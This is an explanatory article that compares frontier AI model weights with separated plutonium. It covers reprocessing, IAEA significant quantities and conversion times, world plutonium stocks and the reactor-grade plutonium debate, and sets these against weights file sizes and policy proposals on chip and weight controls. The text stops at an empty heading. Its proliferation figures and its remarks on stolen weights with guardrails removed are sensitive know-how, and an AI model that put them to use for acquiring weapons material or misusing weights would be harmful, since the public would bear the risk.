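# Frontier AI model weights and separated plutonium as stocks of dangerous material

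## What separated plutonium and model weights are

Separated plutonium is plutonium that a chemical plant has extracted from spent nuclear reactor fuel. It is one of the few materials from which a state can build a nuclear weapon, and the most sensitive one that the civil nuclear industry handles in quantity. Model weights are the numbers produced by training an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone with a copy of the weights, a short program and enough computing hardware can run the model. Some writers on AI policy have compared the two because each is the compact product of a long and costly industrial process, and whoever holds it can use it. If the comparison holds, decades of experience with plutonium may help in deciding how to guard the weights of the most capable AI models, whether to publish them, and how to track copies.

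### From uranium fuel to separated plutonium

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so whoever wants it has to make it, and the place to make it is a reactor. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, variants of the element whose atoms differ in their number of neutrons: about 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Inside a reactor the uranium-235 atoms split, releasing energy and neutrons. Some of those neutrons enter atoms of uranium-238, and a short chain of changes follows:

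uranium-238 + neutron → uranium-239 → neptunium-239 → plutonium-239

The nucleus emits an electron at each of the last two steps, and most of the chain is complete within days. Every power reactor that burns uranium makes plutonium this way, whether or not its operator has a use for it. Fuel leaves a typical power reactor after some years, and by then plutonium makes up about 1 per cent of its heavy metal.

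The spent fuel also contains fission products, the fragments of split atoms, which make it very hard to steal. They emit penetrating gamma radiation, which in freshly discharged fuel can give an unshielded person standing beside it a fatal dose within minutes. Operators move such fuel under water or in heavy shielded casks. The fuel's bulk also makes theft harder. At a plutonium content of 1 per cent, a thief would have to carry off some 800 kg of fuel to get 8 kg of plutonium. The radiation weakens over decades as the fission products decay, so the plutonium in old fuel is less well protected than the plutonium in recently discharged fuel.

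Reprocessing takes this protection away. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of civil nuclear material and inspects it, work called safeguards. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines reprocessing as the separation of nuclear material from the fission products in irradiated material. In the usual method, machines behind thick walls chop up the fuel and dissolve it in nitric acid. An organic solvent then extracts the uranium and plutonium, leaving the fission products behind, and a further step separates the plutonium from the uranium. The plant generally turns the plutonium into an oxide powder and stores it in cans. Plutonium in this form mainly emits alpha particles, which a sheet of paper stops. It remains very dangerous to inhale, but workers can handle it in glove boxes, and a person could carry enough for a weapon. As metal, 8 kg takes up about 0.4 litres.

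According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021), the United States developed reprocessing for its weapons programme during the Second World War, and some of the resulting plutonium went into the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. The civil industry adopted reprocessing later, when planners feared a world shortage of cheap uranium and hoped to rely on breeder reactors, which in theory make more plutonium than they consume. The shortage never came, and no country has developed a breeder suitable for commercial use. The United States gave up civil reprocessing in 1972. China, France, India, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom continued, though the United Kingdom closed its last reprocessing plant in 2022. India obtained a reprocessing plant under cover of its civil breeder programme and used it to separate plutonium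 for weapons.

### Direct-use material, grades and the significant quantity

The IAEA classifies nuclear material by whether it could be used in a weapon without further enrichment (an increase in the share of uranium-235) or irradiation in a reactor. Material that meets this test is called direct-use material. It includes plutonium, uranium-233 and high-enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Natural uranium, low-enriched uranium and thorium are indirect-use materials because they would first need enrichment or irradiation. Plutonium counts as direct-use material even inside spent fuel. Separating it does not change its class, but shortens the IAEA's estimate of the time needed to turn it into weapon components from months to weeks.

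Plutonium is also graded by how much plutonium-240 it contains. This isotope forms when plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, so more of it builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor. Weapon designers prefer to avoid it because it splits spontaneously and releases neutrons that can set off the chain reaction too early. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the usual cutoffs as less than 7 per cent plutonium-240 for weapon-grade plutonium and 19 per cent or more for reactor-grade, with fuel-grade in between. Military reactors produce weapon-grade plutonium by discharging their fuel early, whereas power reactors normally produce reactor-grade.

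IAEA rules class plutonium of every grade as direct-use material and apply the same quantity threshold to all of it. This includes reactor-grade plutonium, whose name might suggest that it is useless for weapons. The only exception is plutonium that is at least 80 per cent plutonium-238, an isotope that gives off a great deal of heat.

That threshold is the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for high-enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses during conversion and manufacture. The IAEA distinguishes the significant quantity from a critical mass, which is the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction.

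The United States Department of Energy uses 4 kg. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, attributes the difference to the assumptions each body makes about the adversary. He does not spell those assumptions out, but a more skilled designer generally needs less material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation associates 8 kg with a first-generation bomb and reports that advanced weapons programmes may need as little as 3.5 kg.

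The significant quantity is a working figure for planning inspections. Moore objects to the common misreading of it as the least amount that will make a bomb. Inspectors aim to visit a plant often enough that nobody could remove a significant quantity between visits, and Moore estimates that cutting the figure from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. The IAEA is chronically short of money, so any change is a political matter among its member states. Moore argues that if a state could build a weapon with less than 8 kg, the system arguably has a gap, and its members should keep asking whether they can accept it.

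### How much there is, and who owns it

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* that the world had about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. That is about 71,000 significant quantities at 8 kg each, or over 140,000 at the Department of Energy's figure of 4 kg. These numbers indicate the size of the stock in which a loss of a few kilograms would have to be noticed, not how many bombs will be made.

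About 140 of the 570 tonnes are in weapons or available for them, with Russia holding some 88 tonnes and the United States 38.4. The other 430 tonnes or so are classed as "not available for weapons". This category covers plutonium that states produced outside their weapons programmes, and also plutonium from those programmes that a state has promised, by agreement or by its own declaration, not to use in weapons. The promise does not change the metal itself, and most of the American share of this category is still in the shape of weapon components.

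IPFM counts 165 of the 430 tonnes as under international safeguards or monitoring. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, oversees the largest part, France's civil stock of about 99 tonnes. Another 47 tonnes belong to states without nuclear weapons. About 15 tonnes are Russian weapon-grade plutonium that a 1997 agreement opens to American monitors, but IPFM thinks it unlikely that the United States currently carries out inspections. Excluding those 15 tonnes leaves about 150.

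Several states also declare their civil plutonium to the IAEA each year. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* puts the total at about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, some 5 tonnes more than a year before. Most of the gap between this figure and the 430 tonnes consists of Russian plutonium of military origin under a pledge of non-use and about 10 tonnes that India sets aside for its breeder reactor. Five owners account for nearly all of the declared stock:

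| Owner | Declared civil plutonium, end of 2024 (tonnes) | Significant quantities at 8 kg (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 116.8 | 14,600 |
| France | 99.25 | 12,400 |
| Russia | 66.1 | 8,300 |
| United States | 49.4 | 6,200 |
| Japan | 44.4 | 5,600 |

Some plutonium is stored outside the country that owns it. Japan, the only one of the five without nuclear weapons, keeps 8.6 tonnes at home, about 21.7 tonnes in the United Kingdom and 14.1 in France. Including this and other foreign-owned material, the United Kingdom holds 140.9 tonnes, the largest civil stock in any country. China last filed a declaration for the end of 2016, when it reported 40.9 kg. The total excludes what it has separated for civil purposes since then.

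### What a model's weights are

An AI model such as the one behind a chatbot is, in mathematical terms, a very long formula. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and gives out a probability for every token that might come next. The formula consists of a great many small units. In its simplest form, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple function *f* to the sum:

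output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The *x*'s are the inputs, which change with every text, while the *w*'s and *b* are parameters, which stay the same. Strictly, only the *w*'s are weights, but the word is commonly used for all of a model's parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how much importance it gives to different aspects of its input. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. A large model today has hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

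Nobody chooses these values by hand. Training starts from random ones, with which the formula produces gibberish. A program then feeds the model a stretch of existing text and looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error, the loss *L*, is −ln *p*. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if it gave it 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Calculus shows how the loss would change with a tiny change in each parameter, and the program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it:

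new *w* = old *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. Repeated over trillions of tokens, such steps turn random numbers into a model that can write, translate and program. Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and further small steps make high-scoring outputs more probable.

The expense comes from the repetition. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a convenient example because the company has published so much about it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* that Mistral trained it over roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. These are accelerators, specialised chips for training and running models. The training run took nearly 6 million chip-hours, before allowing for failed experiments, staff or data collection.

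Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning after a public preview on 6 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work done on the command line, rose from 28 to 41 per cent over those weeks. The training changed the values of the model's roughly one trillion parameters but not their number, so the size of a weights file is a poor guide to what the model can do.

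### What is in the file, and how large it is

The weights file holds long arrays of numbers, each labeled with its place in the formula. It comes with a small description of the model's layout and a list of the tokens the model can handle. The training text is not included, although a model can sometimes reproduce passages of it. Users can run a model with very little code of their own. On the download page for Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, a compressed edition of the model by a software company, the sample code has two working lines. One loads a public software library, and the other names the model so that the library can fetch the weights and spread them over the available chips. The library is much longer, but anyone can get it for free.

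Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. The program applies the formula to the text so far, picks a next token according to the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Inference does not change the weights. Some models use only part of the formula at each step. Mistral Large 4, for example, contains 128 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", of which four work at each step alongside one that is always on, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains. This saves computation but does little to reduce storage. Different tokens use different experts, so the inactive ones must also be available, as Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) points out.

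The size of the file follows from the number of parameters and the number of bits that each one takes up. Mistral (2026) gives 1.05 trillion parameters in total, of which 52 billion are active at a time. There are 8 bits in a byte, so:

- at 16 bits per parameter, 1.05 trillion × 2 bytes = 2.1 terabytes;
- at 8 bits, 1.05 trillion × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes;
- at 4 bits, 1.05 trillion × ½ byte = about 0.5 terabytes.

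Model weights are commonly stored at 16 bits each. Quantisation reduces the number of bits by rounding each weight more coarsely. Real files are somewhat larger than the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight. Spider's Web gives a little over 1 terabyte for Mistral's official 8-bit version and about 610 gigabytes for the official 4-bit one. Most of the surplus in the 4-bit file comes from an extra 8-bit scale factor stored for every sixteen weights, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight and the total to about 590 gigabytes. The rest is presumably parts of the model that Mistral kept at higher precision.

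Rounding can go much further. The smallest edition in Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model on one's own machines, takes up 233 gigabytes, or fewer than 2 bits per parameter. Its most probable next token matched the reference model's in about 91 per cent of cases, compared with about 98 per cent for the 4-bit edition. Unsloth was measuring its own product, and matching single tokens is easier than completing a long task in which mistakes can accumulate. Still, even the official 4-bit file, which keeps close to the model's full abilities, fits on a portable drive that costs about as much as a pair of shoes.

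Anyone can check these figures because Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published the weights for download. Open-weight models are not necessarily open-source in the full sense. Özcan and colleagues note that many "open" releases leave out the training data or much of the code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. According to news.at, Mistral also requires a separate commercial licence from any company that wants to offer the model to others as a service.

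The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access to the outputs. Users send questions over the internet and receive answers, but never the weights. IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples. Both are frontier models, at or near the highest capability of their time. Neither company has published a parameter count, so outsiders can only guess the size of the files. The Mistral Large 4 model was closed at first, and for three weeks in October 2026 customers could use the preview only through Mistral's own service. On 29 October the company put the weights of the improved version on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, where it now invites organisations to run and customise the model themselves.

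Someone who has these weights no longer needs 4,000 GPUs for two months, just as someone who has separated plutonium no longer needs a reactor or a reprocessing plant. Stanciuc reports that the quantised version runs on four GPUs. The question is whether having the weights, like having separated plutonium, means that the hard part is over.

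## Which part of AI is compared with plutonium, and by whom

Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology disagree about which part of AI corresponds to plutonium. Some choose the weights, while others choose the chips used to train and run models and regard the weights as a secret to keep. Critics of the comparison doubt that any part of AI corresponds to plutonium. The choice matters in practice because nuclear controls apply to particular things at particular stages, so anyone who borrows them has to decide what inspectors would count and guards would protect.

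### Weights as the fissile core

*Safety is not Enough* (Argüello, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of weights with bomb material. Irma Argüello chairs NPSGLOBAL, a foundation in Buenos Aires that works on disarmament and non-proliferation. She argues that nuclear danger depends mainly on who can get enough uranium or plutonium of the right quality, not on knowledge, since blueprints for a bomb have existed for decades. She calls AI weights "the fissile core" because they concentrate the text, computation and optimisation that went into training. She concludes that whoever holds a core source of danger should protect it and not give it to people who might do harm with it.

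Argüello wants licensing regimes that treat advanced AI capabilities as geopolitical assets, and clear accountability for anyone who releases open-weight models. She also asks for watermarking, tamper detection and real-time logging. But she notes that once a model is published, its developer can't oversee how it runs, and there is no central audit trail and no way to force an update. Logging would therefore work mainly on models whose weights the developer has kept, so the scheme depends heavily on controlling release.

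She calls the analogy "a warning, not a template" and does not propose copying nuclear institutions. Weights are neither scarce nor hard to copy, which in her view undermines the traditional idea of custody. She also objects that the nuclear system privileged some states over others.

She contrasts dangerous material with less dangerous knowledge, but a weights file is itself information, and anyone who has it can copy it as easily as a blueprint. It resembles material in how its holder can use it. Someone with a blueprint still has to build what it describes, whereas a weights file loaded onto suitable hardware is a working model.

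Writers on computer security reach a similar view of weights by looking at costs. RAND, an American research organisation, describes weights as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, the result of large investments in data, algorithms and computing. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the United States government might respond to AI threats, quotes RAND's researchers as saying that a thief could, in some cases, use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls weights the end product of the entire investment and warns that a thief could remove the model's guardrails and redistribute it.

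### Chips as the controlled material

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to fissile material. Its strategy combines deterrence between states, economic and military competitiveness, and non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. As part of non-proliferation, the paper proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

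They give several reasons. Making advanced chips, like enriching uranium, is intricate and expensive. They also report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computation used to train a model and its performance on standard benchmarks, and compare this with the effect of the amount of fissile material on a weapon's yield. Finally, chips are physical objects, so a state can locate them much more easily than data or algorithms.

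The regime they describe resembles nuclear inspection. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Officials would visit data centres to compare the chips on site with the declared inventory, helped by cameras that reveal tampering, and would verify that obsolete chips had been decommissioned. Chips also allow some controls that plutonium does not. A chip can estimate its location from the delay of signals sent to known landmarks, and its firmware can disable it if it crosses a border without permission or fails to obtain a periodic authorisation.

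Hendrycks and colleagues treat weights separately, as sensitive information. They compare them with the design details of nuclear weapons and with a bioweapon "cookbook", which would be "irreversibly proliferated" once published. They recommend that companies restrict internal access to weights, vet staff and test defences against intrusion. They also want an international agreement against releasing the weights of models with the abilities of an expert virologist. They consider it implausible to keep weights from the most capable states, and aim instead to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders with ideological motives.

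Chips differ from fissile material in one respect that affects control. Plutonium goes into the weapon, and an explosion uses it up or scatters it, whereas chips stay outside the model and can be used to train another. A control regime would therefore need to track what owners were doing with their chips as well as where the chips were. Classifying weights as secrets also has a weakness, because Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that anyone who has the weights can use and modify the AI without its developer's oversight, which is more than someone could do with a weapon design alone.

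Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, puts even more emphasis on chips and would let weights circulate. He argues that most countries cannot train frontier models, so restricting downloads makes them more dependent on foreign providers and pushes some use into places that nobody supervises. He would instead build controls into the chips, which would produce verifiable records of what they were running and limit workloads that lacked such records. An international body similar in function to the IAEA would oversee the system. Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use without these features are a difficulty. He also cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, so even physical objects with a concentrated supply can escape control.

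### Training as enrichment

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also favour controls on chips, but put them at a different point in the nuclear chain. An appendix to their paper compares training with uranium enrichment by setting two production processes side by side:

| Stage | Uranium | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Uranium ore | Materials for chips |
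| First process | Mining | Chip fabrication |
| Intermediate product | Yellowcake, a uranium concentrate | AI chips |
| Second process | Enrichment | Training |
| Final product | Low- or high-enriched uranium | Model below or above some level of capability |

In this comparison, chips correspond to yellowcake, which cannot go into a weapon without further processing. Sastry and colleagues add that even this comparison is inexact, because chips do the processing, and the material they process is data. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

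In the bottom row, which matters most for the comparison with plutonium, a highly capable model corresponds to high-enriched uranium. The IAEA puts this uranium in the same class of direct-use material as plutonium. The diagram therefore places the finished product at the same stage as Argüello does, although the paper uses it mainly to argue for tracking chips. The paper adds in a note that similar considerations apply to plutonium. On the plutonium route, the counterpart of training would be irradiation in a reactor followed by reprocessing.

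They argue for tracking chips partly because the industry is concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (states that coordinate their nuclear export controls) oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while a single company carries out some steps in the chip supply chain. But chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them the way they detect nuclear material. It is also harder to infer what somebody intends to do with a capable model than with enriched uranium.

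Sastry and colleagues then identify a larger problem in "the release of model weights", for which they see "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation". Weapon designs are easy to copy and pass on, but history suggests that they are often not enough to produce a weapon. Published weights, by contrast, would let someone with moderate machine learning expertise bypass the huge computing requirements of training. They conclude that developers need strong cybersecurity, and that governments should act before the weights of dangerous models become widely available.

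The comparison is weaker for release than for possession. A state that gave away plutonium would have less left and could not supply everyone who asked, whereas a developer that publishes weights still has them, as does everyone who downloads a copy. Someone who steals a copy is much more like a plutonium thief, because both have acquired the product of an industrial process without carrying it out.

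### The case against any counterpart

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a group of states cannot keep any input to AI from everyone else as they can plutonium and enriched uranium. Computing power comes closest, but smugglers have evaded the controls on it, Chinese companies may learn to make equivalent chips, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. The commentary describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere.

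The commentary also emphasises that AI and nuclear technology differ in use and value. AI has applications across the economy, whereas the most important geopolitical application of nuclear technology is weapons. Having even an old nuclear weapon changes a state's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves. The commentary therefore favours regulating AI applications through existing institutions and standards, and cites the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization as models.

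The argument about excludability is strongest against a regime that relies on chips alone and weaker when applied to finished models. The commentary attributes nuclear control to finite and geographically concentrated raw materials, but any uranium-fuelled power reactor makes plutonium. Separated plutonium stays scarce because reprocessing is difficult and existing stocks are protected. The commentary also says that companies have an incentive to make models widely available, but they can do that with closed-weight models by selling access to the outputs.

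In *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024), Klyman and Piliero write that nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on a defined process with finite physical inputs. A nuclear explosive requires enrichment or reprocessing, and an advanced model requires specialised chips, most of which are in the United States and China. But they think the important similarities end there. Moving reactors, fuel and scientists across borders is relatively easy to notice, while very little can stop a model from spreading after its release.

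Klyman and Piliero's main objection is that civil and military uses are sharply separated in nuclear technology but not in AI. A model that helps scientists design medicines might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. But plutonium is a poor example of that separation. They describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, yet several countries have reprocessed fuel for civil programmes, and India used a nominally civil plant to obtain plutonium for weapons. Separated plutonium is closer to AI on this point than the low-enriched fuel used in ordinary power reactors is.

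Klyman and Piliero would focus on the conduct of states and companies. The United States and China could agree to limit the use of AI in influence operations, and notify each other of dangerous incidents or the start of large training runs. Companies would carry out risk assessments in secure facilities before deployment, and states would be responsible for their companies' actions, as they are under the Outer Space Treaty. Klyman and Piliero still see a role for chip controls in limiting who can build the most advanced models, and are sceptical mainly about containing a model that already exists.

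### Controlling inputs and products together

These proposals conflict less than their choice of analogies suggests. The nuclear supply chain has controls on both inputs and products. Exporting states restrict enrichment and reprocessing equipment, and the IAEA accounts for the material this equipment produces. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want to secure chips and research ideas as inputs, and weights and AI systems as outputs. The argument of Sastry and colleagues implies that controls on chips need controls on weights, because restricting who can train a model achieves much less if anyone can download it.

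In June 2026, the United States briefly applied export controls to AI models as well as advanced chips. It was already restricting chip exports when the Commerce Department issued an order concerning two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the order on 12 June, and the department ended it on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), this use of export-control law was unprecedented because the order applied even to foreign nationals who merely used a model.

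The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared, so the public account of its terms came from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the order suspended access to the models for anyone who was not a US national. It is easier to suspend access to a service than to take a file away from someone who has it, so the episode is weak evidence that export law could contain weights after they had left a developer's computers.

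Argüello and Gomes still disagree about the release of weights. She considers uncontrolled release the central danger, while he considers the circulation of weights a benefit worth preserving through controls on hardware. Their disagreement depends on whether such controls could cover enough of the world's chips, including those sold before the controls existed.

### What Hatz found in 43 comparisons

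Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and policy. She searched two academic databases, a preprint repository and the web for English-language articles and reports, using terms such as "nonproliferation" and "IAEA" together with "artificial intelligence". She scanned titles, abstracts and introductions to select works that focused mainly on AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, and found others in the reference lists of those works. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no explicit recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to particular uses of AI.

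The works fall into four areas: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. They draw on widely different nuclear precedents, from the secrecy of the Manhattan Project to liability law for power stations, and only some deal with fissile material. If the IAEA model failed for AI, other comparisons with nuclear history could therefore still be valid. Likewise, a useful lesson from reactor safety would not show that model weights resemble plutonium.

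Hatz's central finding is that an analogy can be useful without supplying a policy to copy. Nuclear strategy provides concepts for describing rivalry between states, and early plans for international control of atomic energy make ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss. The comparison can also show which parts of nuclear policy will not transfer to AI. Many works that consider an "IAEA for AI" conclude that software is too diffuse and changes too quickly to be monitored in the same way, so some focus on chips instead.

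She selected works that draw lessons from the nuclear domain, and their authors will mostly be people who think there are lessons to draw, so the 43 works cannot show how often the comparison misleads. The finding about failed transfers is still useful. If a method of controlling plutonium won't work for weights because weights can be copied, there is no need to try it.

### The test of a finished product

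Model weights resemble separated plutonium in the relevant sense if the hard, visible and expensive steps are already done by the time someone holds them, and few such steps remain. Scarcity and physical form affect which controls would work, but they aren't part of this test, because weights that are easy to copy are still a finished product.

Plutonium comes close to passing the test, at least for a crude weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Lackner and Kara (2025) write that a group without state backing probably could not build a modern nuclear weapon, but might build a crude device using public information. They report that experts generally regard access to nuclear material as the main bottleneck. Yellowcake fails the test because its owner still needs an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

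Someone who has chips but no weights still needs data, algorithms, skilled staff and a long training run to get a frontier model. Sastry and colleagues say such a run often requires thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Someone who already has the weights can skip all of this.

Running the model, however, is seldom the holder's final aim, so the same weights may be a finished product for one purpose and an early ingredient for another. Someone who wants a program written may have almost nothing left to do once the model is running, but someone who wants a biological weapon still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, only some of which the model can supply.

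## The steps between holding the stock and doing harm with it

Someone who holds separated plutonium still has to make a weapon from it, and the IAEA has estimated how long part of that work would take. Model weights and suitable hardware are enough to get a working model within hours. The model can then carry out some kinds of harmful acts itself but can only give advice on other kinds.

### From plutonium to weapon components

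The IAEA uses the term "conversion time" for the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. Its estimates depend on the form of the material at the start:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| The same materials as unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
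| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months |

In the second row, pure plutonium compounds fall towards the short end of the range, and mixtures and scrap towards the long end. The oxide powder that reprocessing plants usually produce would therefore take little longer than metal.

These figures apply to a holder who has prepared thoroughly. The IAEA assumes that the necessary facilities exist and that their operators have tested the processes, for example by making dummy components from a substitute material. It also assumes that someone has made, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. The estimates exclude the time needed to move the material to the facility and assemble the weapon. An earlier edition, the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001), adds that the diversion would be part of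 a plan to finish at least one device with minimal risk of discovery.

Inspectors have good reason to assume so much preparation. Shea, then an IAEA official, explained in his 1999 article *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty* that safeguards in states that have renounced nuclear weapons should alert other countries before such a state acquires its first one. The 2001 glossary therefore gives inspectors one month to detect a sudden diversion of unirradiated direct-use material, three months for irradiated direct-use material and a year for indirect-use material. The deadlines can be longer in states where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

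A fully prepared state could make components from plutonium metal in an estimated ten days, almost three weeks before the one-month goal requires inspectors to notice. *Plutonium Isotopics*, a conference paper from the Australian Safeguards Office in the late 1990s, calls the adequacy of the goal debatable and notes that the IAEA had considered a two-week goal for metal but had not introduced it.

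Anyone less prepared than the IAEA's hypothetical state would need longer. Besides plutonium, a weapon needs conventional explosives, electronics to set them off and a means of delivery. It also needs people who can design the device and work safely with a toxic metal. A state can do much of this before it has any plutonium, but a small group would have to do it in hiding. In *Purex and Pyro are Not the Same*, Hannum, Marsh and Stanford (2005) consider a terrorist plutonium bomb a remote prospect because the task is so complex, but say the possibility cannot be ignored. Even the crude device that Lackner and Kara think such a group might manage would take skill, equipment and time after the theft.

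### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

The difficulty of making a weapon also depends on the mixture of isotopes in the plutonium. IAEA rules treat nearly all plutonium the same regardless of this mixture, and the Australian Safeguards Office describes this as a policy position. Fast neutrons can split every isotope of plutonium, so in theory someone could build an explosive from any grade, though its yield might be unpredictable. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) states that virtually any combination of isotopes can be used in a weapon, though not all are "equally convenient or efficient".

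The best-known evidence that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in a nuclear explosive is a US underground test in Nevada in 1962. According to the US Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, the device used reactor-grade plutonium in place of weapon-grade, and the test succeeded. The department gives the yield only as less than 20 kilotons, so outsiders cannot tell how much the poorer material reduced the device's performance.

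There is also doubt about whether the plutonium in the 1962 test would count as reactor-grade today. According to the Australian paper, the American definition then covered all plutonium with more than 7 per cent plutonium-240. The present lower limit of 19 per cent dates from the early 1970s, when the fuel-grade category was introduced. The United States has never published the composition of the plutonium in the test, but the paper cites suggestions, including one in a French government publication, that it would now count as fuel-grade and was probably closer to weapon-grade than to reactor-grade. If so, the test is weaker evidence about the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel. For a pressurised-water reactor, a common type of power reactor, the paper gives typical figures of 56 per cent plutonium-239 and 24 per cent plutonium-240.

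Plutonium of this kind is harder to use in a weapon. The plutonium-240 can set off the chain reaction too early, and the device may then blow apart before much of the material has reacted, which weapon designers call a fizzle. The heavier isotopes also give off more radiation and heat. But even a simple design that fizzles could release the energy of one or a few kilotons of conventional explosive, hundreds of times more than a large truck bomb.

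Mark (1993), in *Explosive properties of reactor-grade plutonium*, examined whether a terrorist organisation or a state close to building nuclear weapons could use plutonium from power-reactor fuel to cause a significantly damaging explosion. Mark, who had led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, concluded that such plutonium was potentially explosive no matter how long the fuel had been in the reactor.

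American weapon makers nevertheless took steps to avoid the poorer grades. The Australian paper reports that they mixed fuel-grade plutonium with an especially pure grade to stretch their supply of weapon-grade, and picked out the weapon-grade plutonium in some fuel-grade assemblies. In the 1980s the United States ran a programme to develop ways to separate the isotopes. The paper infers that anyone planning to divert plutonium would prefer material low in plutonium-240.

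That inference is sound for a state that can choose its material, but a preference for better plutonium does not show that other grades are useless. A military that wants reliable missile warheads has different needs from a group that wants one explosion. According to a Los Alamos report summary reproduced in SRS Watch's *DOE* (2021), states prefer weapon-grade or purer plutonium for missiles, whereas terrorists and some states would prefer fuel-grade or reactor-grade, partly to reduce the risk of detection. *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones, 2018) also rejects a sharp division between usable and unusable plutonium.

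The two sides disagree less about policy than about the technical question. The Australian paper proposes stricter controls on plutonium closer to weapon-grade, including a higher probability of detecting its diversion, but does not ask for weaker controls on reactor-grade plutonium. It also proposes that plants reprocess fuel containing the more attractive plutonium only together with ordinary spent fuel, so that the product is a mixture less suited to weapons. In 1996 spent fuel under safeguards contained at least 800 kg of this more attractive plutonium, or about 100 significant quantities. Some of it is produced by accident. In the early 1970s leaks forced the operator of the Dresden-2 power reactor in the United States to remove its whole first load of fuel, which contained a few hundred kilograms of plutonium that was 89 to 95 per cent plutonium-239. Opponents of separate rules fear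 that governments would conclude from them that reactor-grade plutonium is harmless.

### What it takes to run the weights

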